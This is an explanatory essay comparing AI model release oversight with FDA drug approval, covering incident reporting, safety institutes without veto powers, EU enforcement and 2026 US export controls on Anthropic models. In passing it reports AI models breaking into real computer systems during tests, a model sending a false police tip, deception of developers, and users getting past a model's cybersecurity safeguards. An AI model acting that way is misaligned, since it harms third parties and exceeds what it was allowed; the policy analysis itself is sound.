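Once a drug is on sale, its maker must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Most side effects go unreported, and underreporting can also hide problems in the staged release of an AI model. If a model made a dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000 conversations, and 10,000 early users had 100 conversations each, there would be about ten such mistakes. If users reported one mistake in 20, the company would have only about a 39 per cent chance of receiving even one report, and it might easily conclude that the first stage had gone well.

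Unlike drug companies, AI companies can often go back and read what their product did. After finding its first three incidents, Anthropic searched far more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, from which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. But an incomplete search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked a set that included a fourth break-in, from January. Reading customers' conversations would also raise privacy problems that reading test transcripts doesn't, and a company that publishes its model's weights gets no transcripts from people who run the model themselves.

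Some harms, like the deaths in the arrhythmia trial, don't show up in individual reports. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a placebo-controlled trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. If an AI model made programmers slightly more likely to leave a security flaw in their code, a company would likewise need a comparison group to detect the effect.

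Follow-up studies are supposed to find harms like these, but companies that are already selling a drug often don't finish them. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had met only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments five years later. Staged release could help, because a company that wants a larger group of users still has a reason to finish studying the smaller one. The regulator would have to make the next stage depend on the study's results, a condition that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set for itself in the cases above.

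A company can withdraw an online model from everyone within minutes, much faster than a drug maker can recall a drug from pharmacies and homes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model. A rule for stopping a staged release is of little use once the weights are published, as they were with GPT-2. Switching off a model can hurt the hospitals and businesses that depend on it, so a regulator might sometimes prefer to restrict only one dangerous function.

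### Reporting AI incidents

AI law has begun to copy the reporting of harm from drug regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Congress has passed no equivalent federal law.

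California defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified, though few people would call it minor. Drug law sets a lower threshold for harm, since a side effect can be reportable if it puts one patient in hospital.

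A deadline also does little unless companies have to look for incidents. The deadline for drug reports runs from when the company learns of the problem. Anthropic told the three organisations about its July findings within days of making them, but the earliest of those break-ins dated from April. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it.

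Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from companies and institutes that chose to publish. One disclosure led to another. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and in September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. These accounts are unusually frank but hard to combine. AISI counted 19 actions in ten of 122 runs. In its first review, Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model had broken into a real system. AISI's share of runs is nearly 2,000 times as high, but the difference doesn't measure relative danger, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access for one hard exercise, while Anthropic searched a huge collection of tests that mostly had nothing wrong with them. The FDA, by contrast, can pool reports because companies send them to one place in a standard form.

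METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. Its work at OpenAI shows both the value of outside investigation and the weakness of doing it by invitation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company, including return visits after they asked for better data. They received more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI also defined the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting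 investigators again. FDA inspectors don't depend on invitations because they have a legal right to enter drug factories.

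## Why the safety institutes were not given approval powers

The British and American safety institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and neither can stop a release. Both governments were open about these limits but explained only some of their reasons for them.

### What the founding documents rule out

In November 2023 the UK government wrote that its new institute "is not a regulator". In its tests, the institute would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it would not be responsible for release decisions. Developers would still have to test their own models and fix what they found.

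The AI Safety Institute repeated these limits in February 2024 and added that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to companies. A drug regulator could hardly attach that disclaimer to its tests, because a firm that lost an approval over a faulty test would challenge the decision. The disclaimer makes more sense for an institute that does not approve or reject models.

By its first anniversary, the institute had tested 16 models. In *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed a model's safety. Without that rule, a company could have advertised a completed test as official approval.

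The American institute belongs to NIST, which has worked on measurement and standards for more than 120 years. The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could ignore the suggestions or stop cooperating. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 but kept the voluntary approach. NIST later renegotiated the two agreements and added others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

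There are at least five plausible explanations for this design, and the governments gave only some of them as reasons.

| Explanation | Did a government give it as a reason? |
|---|---|
| The science of testing was too young | Yes, in Britain |
| No law gave the institutes the power | No, though it was true in both countries |
| Strict rules might drive away investment or help China | Partly, in the United States in 2025 |
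| Companies might stop giving access | No, this is an inference |
| Testers who also license might lose candour or independence | Not in 2023, but German commentators made a similar case in 2026 |

### A young science

In 2024, the AI Safety Institute called safety testing "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice" and concluded that its tests could not be comprehensive. The government had already warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards worked. This was a fair account of the tests at the time, since a model's score on 101 microbiology questions was not a responsible basis for banning or certifying it.

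But the state of the science better explains why the institutes don't certify models than why they lack powers. An institute needs good tests to declare a model safe, but it needs much less to demand access to a model, make a company run a particular test, or delay a release when anyone can get past the safeguards with basic prompting. Congress let the FDA object to new drugs in 1938, ten years before Hill's team published the streptomycin trial. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's ability to set testing rules depends heavily on its power to refuse approval, so waiting for mature tests before granting any power may slow their development.

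If the main obstacle had been that the science of testing was young, the institutes should have gained powers as it developed. Britain's institute now has £66 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), but it still cannot block a release. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, and the plans give it no regulatory role either. One could reply that the models have improved as fast as the tests, so the science is still young compared with what it has to measure. That is reasonable, but the same argument could be used to withhold powers from the institutes indefinitely.

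### No law gave them the power

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that NIST's statute lets it develop standards and support voluntary commitments, but not enforce them or punish anyone. So the commerce secretary could not have given the US institute a veto by changing its official duties. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and ministers created it without an act of Parliament.

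This explains what the institutes could do when they opened, but not why no law gave them approval powers. Rishi Sunak's government had a majority in the House of Commons, which is usually enough for a British government to pass the laws it wants. Landi (2023), in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*, reports that Sunak expected "binding requirements" to become necessary but wanted to move quickly without laws for the time being. So Britain had no such law largely because the government chose to wait.

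A US president cannot count on Congress in the same way. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, used export controls to withhold two Anthropic models without any approval law. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise. Without a statute, the institute had no approval power, but the government could still withhold models.

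### Investment and the race with China

The best evidence that economic worries mattered is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the American institute's new name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He told the renamed centre to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Given these instructions, he was unlikely to want the centre to license American models.

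But Lutnick made his statement about 19 months after the Biden administration announced the institute. It helps explain why the next administration added no powers, but it is poor evidence about the original design.

British ministers also hoped for economic gains, and in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* they spoke of leading the world in seizing the benefits of AI. They may well have rejected licensing because they feared losing investors, but these remarks don't show that. Fear of China is harder to find in the British documents. China attended the summit where Sunak launched the institute, and signed the joint declaration on AI risks.

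China's rules also weaken the argument that a country with a veto must fall behind. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that worries about pre-release vetting, points out that the Chinese government already has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. Chinese companies still build strong models. However, the veto also covers the content the products may produce, so it is weak evidence of how much long safety trials would slow a country down.

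Mark and Scher even think approval could help a country compete, because it could keep a company from releasing a powerful model that rivals would then copy. This argument is most convincing for models whose weights are published. Delaying a model that people can use only through a website would do less to protect its secrets and would cost its developer sales.

### Access as a favour

Senior figures from seven AI companies welcomed Britain's institute in the government's launch announcement. They praised its plans for testing, research and measurement, and none suggested that it should control releases. Even Sam Altman, who had asked American senators for a licensing agency six months earlier, mentioned only the science of evaluation. The government may have suspected that the companies would withdraw their support if the institute could veto releases, but it did not say so.

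In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi corrected a New York Times report that Britain had an approval system, and explained that AI companies cooperate with voluntary testing because they find it useful. Governments can offer knowledge that private testers lack, especially about weapons.

Britain also has less bargaining power than the United States, because most of the companies whose models it tests are American. If Britain demanded too much, a company could launch elsewhere first. British testers would then lose early access to the model, although people in Britain might still be exposed to its effects, such as cyberattacks from abroad.

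Castro describes the American centre as a collaborator and the European Union, with its legal duties and penalties, as an adversary. He mentions that European officials were frustrated at being left out of some testing arrangements. This may be the best sign that regulators with legal powers get less access, but the exclusion could have other causes, such as American secrecy about national security.

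The FDA is a counterexample to the idea that testers must rely on companies' goodwill. It can refuse approval, so it doesn't need much goodwill, and Parke-Davis had to send it 72,000 pages about an anaesthetic. Goodwill has not served the testers of AI models very well. Britain's institute has sometimes had only a few days with a new model, or no early access at all. Explaining the institutes' lack of approval powers by their need for goodwill is also somewhat circular, because they need it for access only as long as no law requires companies to provide that access.

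Requiring access by law could still make companies less willing to help voluntarily. A law can force a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it is harder to make engineers point out that a test is using the wrong settings or mention a worrying result from an unfinished experiment. Drug firms have a reason to help because they want approval. If a law required access but gave the regulator no say over release, AI companies might do only the minimum.

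### Testers who also license

The case for keeping testers apart from regulators is clearest in the debate about Germany's institute. On 8 June 2026, the country's National Security Council decided to create it. LawAI explains that the institute is starting as a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. Both agencies have enforcement powers, and the Federal Network Agency has a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany.

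This could make developers nervous. If a company lets the German institute examine an unreleased model and the testers find a serious weakness, the Federal Network Agency could, in theory, use the information to ask the European Commission to act against the company. The next company might then share less. LawAI suggests that the institute pass on only general findings about AI risks and withhold confidential information about particular developers.

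That would protect access, but if a developer refused to fix a dangerous fault, the people who knew about it could not tell the people with the power to act. An exception for serious and immediate danger would help, but developers would worry about how officials might interpret it.

A licensing agency also has its own decisions to defend. If it approves a model and later finds a fault that it should have noticed, publishing the finding means admitting a mistake. The United States addresses this problem in aviation by having the FAA certify aircraft and a separate board investigate crashes. AI law could similarly let one body test models and another decide on releases.

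The British and American founding documents do not give this as a reason for withholding powers. The British paper does call for independent evaluations, but it means independence from commercial pressure. Testers who rely on invitations also have trouble staying independent of that pressure, as METR admitted in its OpenAI report. Ilott and Leung expected a firmer legal basis to give their institute more "power and independence", so they evidently did not think it had to choose between the two.

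The founding documents best support the explanation that the science of testing AI models was still young. The wish to keep voluntary access to the models probably does more to explain why the arrangement has lasted, but this is an inference.

### What Congress would have to write

An American agency could not start approving AI models on its own initiative. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes control of something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The agency could regulate pollution from power plants, but the law did not clearly let it reorganise the energy market.

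Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI approval would raise the same issue, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. A second decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), made it harder for an agency to rely on an old or vague law, because courts no longer have to defer to the agency's reading of it. Congress would need to make clear that the agency could restrict the release of models, though it would not need to list every test.

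President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government obtain goods it needs for national defence. The law lets the government collect information from companies, so it suits a reporting rule fairly well, but it is a poor basis for a veto. A president can use it to put defence orders first or stop people hoarding scarce materials, but model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. Nobody had successfully challenged the order in court by the time President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so judges never settled how much the law allows.

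Even with a new statute, an agency might struggle to write its rules fast enough. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft of an important rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take about eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. A complicated rule may stay open for comment for 180 days, which brings the total to almost a year, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

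Congress could shorten the process by exempting AI rules from some of these steps. That would make the rules more current but give companies and the public less chance to spot mistakes. Alternatively, the statute could set the aims and let the agency agree on detailed tests with each developer, as *Certified Safe* proposes. The agency would still have to treat developers consistently and explain its decisions, since courts can overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions.

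Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes FDA-style approval but also wants Congress to act. He argues that a statute would at least force officials to publish reasons and allow appeals, which they do not have to do when they improvise with other powers.

### The free-speech objection

A rule that requires government permission before publishing something is a "prior restraint", and American courts are very suspicious of such rules. Whether requiring approval for AI models would be a prior restraint depends partly on whether a model is speech.

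*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the US Constitution protects what AI models produce, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. On this view, requiring a licence for a chatbot is a little like requiring one for a newspaper.

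Mark and Scher think this is only partly right. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, and probably also the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but they do not expect the same protection for the weights. In a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle, an appeals court distinguished code that people can read from code that only instructs a machine. People do not read a model's weights to learn what an engineer thinks. But that decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

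Courts could uphold a licensing system even if models do count as speech. They have accepted some licences for expression if the official must follow clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it had too few of these protections.

Requiring the government to justify a refusal would make AI approval rather unlike drug approval. The FDA can refuse a drug because the firm has not shown that it is safe. Under the rule for speech, an AI regulator would have to show why a model should not be released, and uncertainty alone might not be enough. That is closer to the 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA a limited time to object. Mark and Scher add that the protections may be unnecessary if a court decides that a rule ignores the content of speech,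 but it is hard to say that of a test for whether a chatbot explains how to make a virus.

A rule about content must meet a stricter legal standard, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher find some hope for regulators in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. A narrow test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would therefore have a fair chance in court, and a much better one than a test for political bias.

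The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not apply in Britain, so it cannot explain why Britain gave its institute no veto. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that in the United States even milder rules, such as laws requiring AI companies to disclose information, may violate the amendment. They describe California as an early test case.

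### Britain's missing bill

Sunak lost office in July 2024 before proposing any binding requirements. The Labour Party had promised in its manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ilott and Leung wrote that the new government also planned to give the institute a legal basis, so that developers would know how they were expected to work with it.

More than two years later, the government has not introduced that bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers in October 2026 as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. That month the government announced smaller measures, including changes to existing legislation and a new way of responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

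Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Testing would then no longer depend entirely on a company's consent. The powers would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain, but most of the leading developers want British customers.

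### Powers without approval in the European Union

The European Union has given a regulator enforcement powers over general-purpose models without requiring it to approve them before release. Under the AI Act, the developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

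| Body | Can it demand information? | Must it approve a product before release? | Can it restrict a product later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | No | No | No |
| The American centre | No | No | No |
| Germany's institute, as planned | No | No | No |
| The EU's AI Office and Commission | Yes | No | Yes |
| The FDA, for new drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European system is a middle option between voluntary testing and a full licence. Developers can release a model without waiting for official permission. But the European Commission may learn about a danger only after millions of people are using the model, and ordering its withdrawal does little good if the weights are already public.

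The AI Office will also be a useful test of whether enforcement powers reduce a tester's access to information. If developers give it less information than they give Britain's institute, the argument for keeping testers separate from regulators will look stronger. It is too early to tell. Castro reported the European officials' frustration in May 2026, three months before the enforcement powers began.

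National institutes are still needed alongside the AI Office. LawAI points out that the Office looks at risks to the EU as a whole, while national security remains the job of each member country. Germany wants its own testers partly so that it does not have to rely on what foreign institutes choose to share.

### Starting without a veto

People who think the institutes are too weak can take some comfort from Carpenter and Ezell's history of drug law, because the 1906 act gave officials no veto either. But a 1902 law had already created something like an approval system for vaccines. Lawmakers could likewise start by requiring approval for one narrow group of AI models, such as those that have dangerous biological abilities and whose weights the developer wants to publish.

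Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter rules how to define the models they cover, which tests are informative, how to observe development and how to stop companies evading the rules. Several countries can try different approaches and compare the results, although this gets harder if they all adopt the same rules too early.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in comments published by Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She thought that barriers to release would only lengthen the time when companies have advanced models that outsiders cannot examine. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants compulsory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents and more information about internal use. A future regulator would learn things from light rules like these that it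 could not learn from a few days of voluntary testing before each release.

But learning does not automatically lead to better law. Carpenter and Ezell stress that regulation can weaken as well as strengthen over time. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, which gave officials little time to learn from it. Knowledge alone did not produce the veto in drug law either, since Congress acted only after disasters.

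Carpenter and Ezell recognise that learning step by step could be too slow, because the worst AI risks may call for strict rules before regulators have had time to learn. The United States took 32 years to get from the 1906 act to reviewing new drugs before sale, while AI models have already changed a great deal in the three years since the British institute opened.

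## Government control of model releases in the United States in 2026

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model, but in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. A month earlier, a White House official had said that new models should have to go through the same kind of process as new drugs.

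### From "an FDA drug" to a postponed order

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, which advises the president on economic policy, said that the administration was considering an executive order on models that might create security weaknesses. The immediate worry was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was good at finding software flaws. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting such models "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this rule was stricter than the one Marcus had asked the Senate for in 2023, which would have let a company reach millions of users before any outside review.

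The White House soon retreated. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly tamped down Hassett's comments inside the administration (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser until March, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months anyway, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone. A leaked draft of the order gave the government 90 days' access to the most capable models before launch, but only if companies agreed, and ruled out compulsory licensing.

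Some people in the industry thought even this order went too far. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks each spoke to him in the hours before the ceremony. Trump then postponed the signing, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

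Görgen remarks that the FDA keeps its approval rules even when they might inconvenience drug companies. The FDA has given way to pressure at times, but its basic rules are set by statute, so a few phone calls to the president can't cancel them.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, twelve days later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

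The benchmark is a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so government testers could be the first people outside the company to use it.

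The section on AI models ends by saying that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause, of a kind usual in executive orders, says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company unhappy with the NSA's classification can't rely on the order in court.

The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing viruses but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not count as covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps, such as major developers declining to take part or the review being too short to find a danger. The order also provided no new money to carry it out.

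The NSA was chosen after the spy agencies argued with the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre, CAISI. Görgen reports that CAISI announced agreements with three more companies on 5 May and deleted the details from its website within days.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers might not know in advance whether their models were covered, because the criteria were secret. They also warned that the voluntary arrangements might become difficult for companies to refuse, which already looked right ten days after Trump signed the order.

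### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. Such controls normally stop companies from sending weapons technology or advanced chips abroad, but they also restrict what foreigners inside the United States can use. Brennan Center (2026) describes their effect as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Londoño reports that Anthropic found the mandate too complicated to enforce user by user. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

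The controls were an odd response to a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, because American criminals could have used it as easily as foreign ones. As written, the controls would not have stopped American criminals from using it. They protected people from those criminals only because Anthropic could not comply without a complete shutdown.

Londoño adds that another private company had raised the alarm, and that the government based its decision on verbal evidence, without a report from an expert evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and had been assured that it was safe. If so, a company could cooperate with government testers and still lose its product three days after launch. This account comes largely from Anthropic, and the government has not published a detailed account of its own.

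After private talks, the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began. Fable 5 now had tighter safeguards that sent users to weaker models more often. In that respect, the intervention somewhat resembled a drug review in which the FDA insists on a stronger warning or a lower dose. But nobody outside the talks knows what requirements the new version had to meet.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency three years earlier, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From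 Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model more widely.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restrictions on OpenAI that delayed GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry, which seems right. The earlier export controls on Anthropic had looked like possible revenge, because the Pentagon had been fighting the company since February over the terms on which the armed forces could use its models, and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". That quarrel may still have affected how harshly officials acted, since Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

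### The secret framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed this to CBS News and said the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents. The White House also refused to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

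Five weeks later, the framework was still unpublished. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies had read it, while the government had largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-September it received 132 pages and shared them with Gary Marcus. The pages revealed little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, which is subtitled "Very partly". In early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, despite having reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

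The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, as Britain's institute does with its methods. Published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But the government could publish the steps of a review, the names of the officials who decide, and a general description of what counts as too dangerous without revealing the test questions. The FDA protects drug companies' trade secrets and still tells every company what evidence it wants.

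In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This is the closest the federal government has come to a general testing requirement, and it too came from the White House rather than Congress.

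### How the practice compares with drug approval

In June 2026 the US government had something like the power to block a model's release, but no US law required testing before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot block their release.

| Element | New drugs | AI models in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Animal tests and clinical trials | None by law; the White House wants outside auditors in place by 31 December |
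| Published standard | Adequate safety tests and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | A classified threshold for covered models, and no public standard for a safe one |
| Dossier | A New Drug Application containing the firm's evidence | None that the public knows of |
| Reasons | The FDA must tell the firm why it refuses | None published in detail |
| Deadline | A target of six to ten months for the final review | Up to 30 days' access, but no date for a decision |
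| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | Private talks |
| Agency | A civilian regulator with outside advisers | The NSA classifies models, while the Commerce Department and White House intervene |

The lack of a clear standard for approval does the most damage. A drug company runs expensive trials because it knows roughly what results will get its product approved. An AI company that fears a veto but doesn't know how to avoid one has less reason to spend money on better tests, and may do better to spend it on lobbyists. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that even the administration did not seem to know what safety practices would satisfy it.

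The FDA is not fully independent either. It belongs to the health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. But career scientists make most of its decisions, and it often publishes its reviews of approved drugs, while the NSA keeps nearly everything secret. An FDA reviewer is also not normally a customer for the drug, whereas the NSA has a second interest in the models it classifies, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to spies. In a memorandum three days after the June order, the president told the national security agencies to give their own staff access to the most advanced models.

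Hardly anyone in government understands hacking better than the NSA. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to see advanced models early. This is a good argument for letting the NSA test the models, but it doesn't follow that the NSA should decide which models need a review.

Even a company willing to fight would have found it difficult to appeal in June. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the usual rules on public comment and court review. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the law, but that might take months. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

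### Thirty days in 2026 and sixty in 1938

The order's 30-day window looks a little like the waiting period in the 1938 drug law, which let a firm start selling a new drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. Under both, the product is expected to go ahead unless officials find something wrong.

Under the 1938 law, a firm could not sell its drug during the review period, and the FDA could extend that period or refuse the application after giving the firm a hearing. The 2026 order doesn't require developers to take part, and it gives the officials who examine a model no power to refuse it.

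Once the review period ended, though, the 1938 law protected companies better. The firm could sell its drug, and the FDA needed new evidence and another hearing to suspend sales. AI developers get no similar protection when the 30 days end. The Commerce Department can apply export controls the next day or a year later, whatever the testers found.

The FDA's 30-day review before a drug's first human trial is a closer match to the order's window, because both come before anyone outside the firm uses the product. In both cases, the firm may go ahead if officials don't object. Unlike officials under the order, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, and it must explain why.

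Thirty days would be a long time for testing by current standards, several times what Britain's institute usually gets. It is enough for a thorough set of hacking exercises, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

### Was it a licence?

Many people thought the government was in effect licensing models. Ball, Lee and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, held this view, and an October article in the legal publication Lawfare described a "de facto" licensing system. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had described the approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

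The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI complied with a request, not an order, two weeks after the government shut down its rival's models. A company that expects punishment may treat a request as an order. Still, a licence normally has public conditions that companies can try to meet. The government's power in June was closer to a veto that it might or might not use, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

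The Center for American Progress calls the June controls a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. That is a fair political criticism, but it is less clear that the controls contradict the order legally. The order's disclaimer says only that one section does not authorise a licence, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Just Security argued that the president could not have created compulsory licensing by order alone, because courts would have stopped any attempt without a plausible basis in statute. Export controls have a statutory basis, but it is unclear whether Congress meant the statute to cover members of the public typing questions into a website.

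Londoño thinks the administration created an "FDA for AI" in practice, and possibly something worse, because the FDA at least follows an established process and has to decide on technical grounds. His complaint about procedure is hard to rebut, but the comparison overstates the evidence behind the administration's decisions. The administration copied the FDA's power to keep a product off the market, which companies resent, without the trials that help a regulator decide when to use it.

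The government may also have been right to act. If officials believed that anyone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to attack hospitals or power stations, they could hardly wait for Congress to pass a law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the move may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this version of that power "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

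Drug law shows that an emergency power can include safeguards. Since 1962 the health secretary has been able to suspend a drug's approval immediately if it is an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must then offer the company a quick hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Urgency may therefore excuse the lack of a hearing on 12 June, but it does not explain why the public still had no proper account of the evidence months later. The emergency argument is also weaker for GPT-5.6, because nobody had publicly identified a comparable flaw in it.

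RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays of 12 and 19 days are too short to have those effects by themselves. Uncertainty could do more harm, since a company planning its next launch can't tell whether to expect no delay, two weeks, or six months.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. Published two days after the order and before the export controls, it describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a workable compulsory system, because the government could measure when a model crossed a dangerous threshold.

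The main fault of a threshold based on computing power is that it goes out of date as training becomes cheaper. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem. The benchmark could also give the government years of comparable scores. But it would only show which models deserve a closer look, not which are safe to release. While it stays classified, outside researchers also can't check whether it measures the right things.

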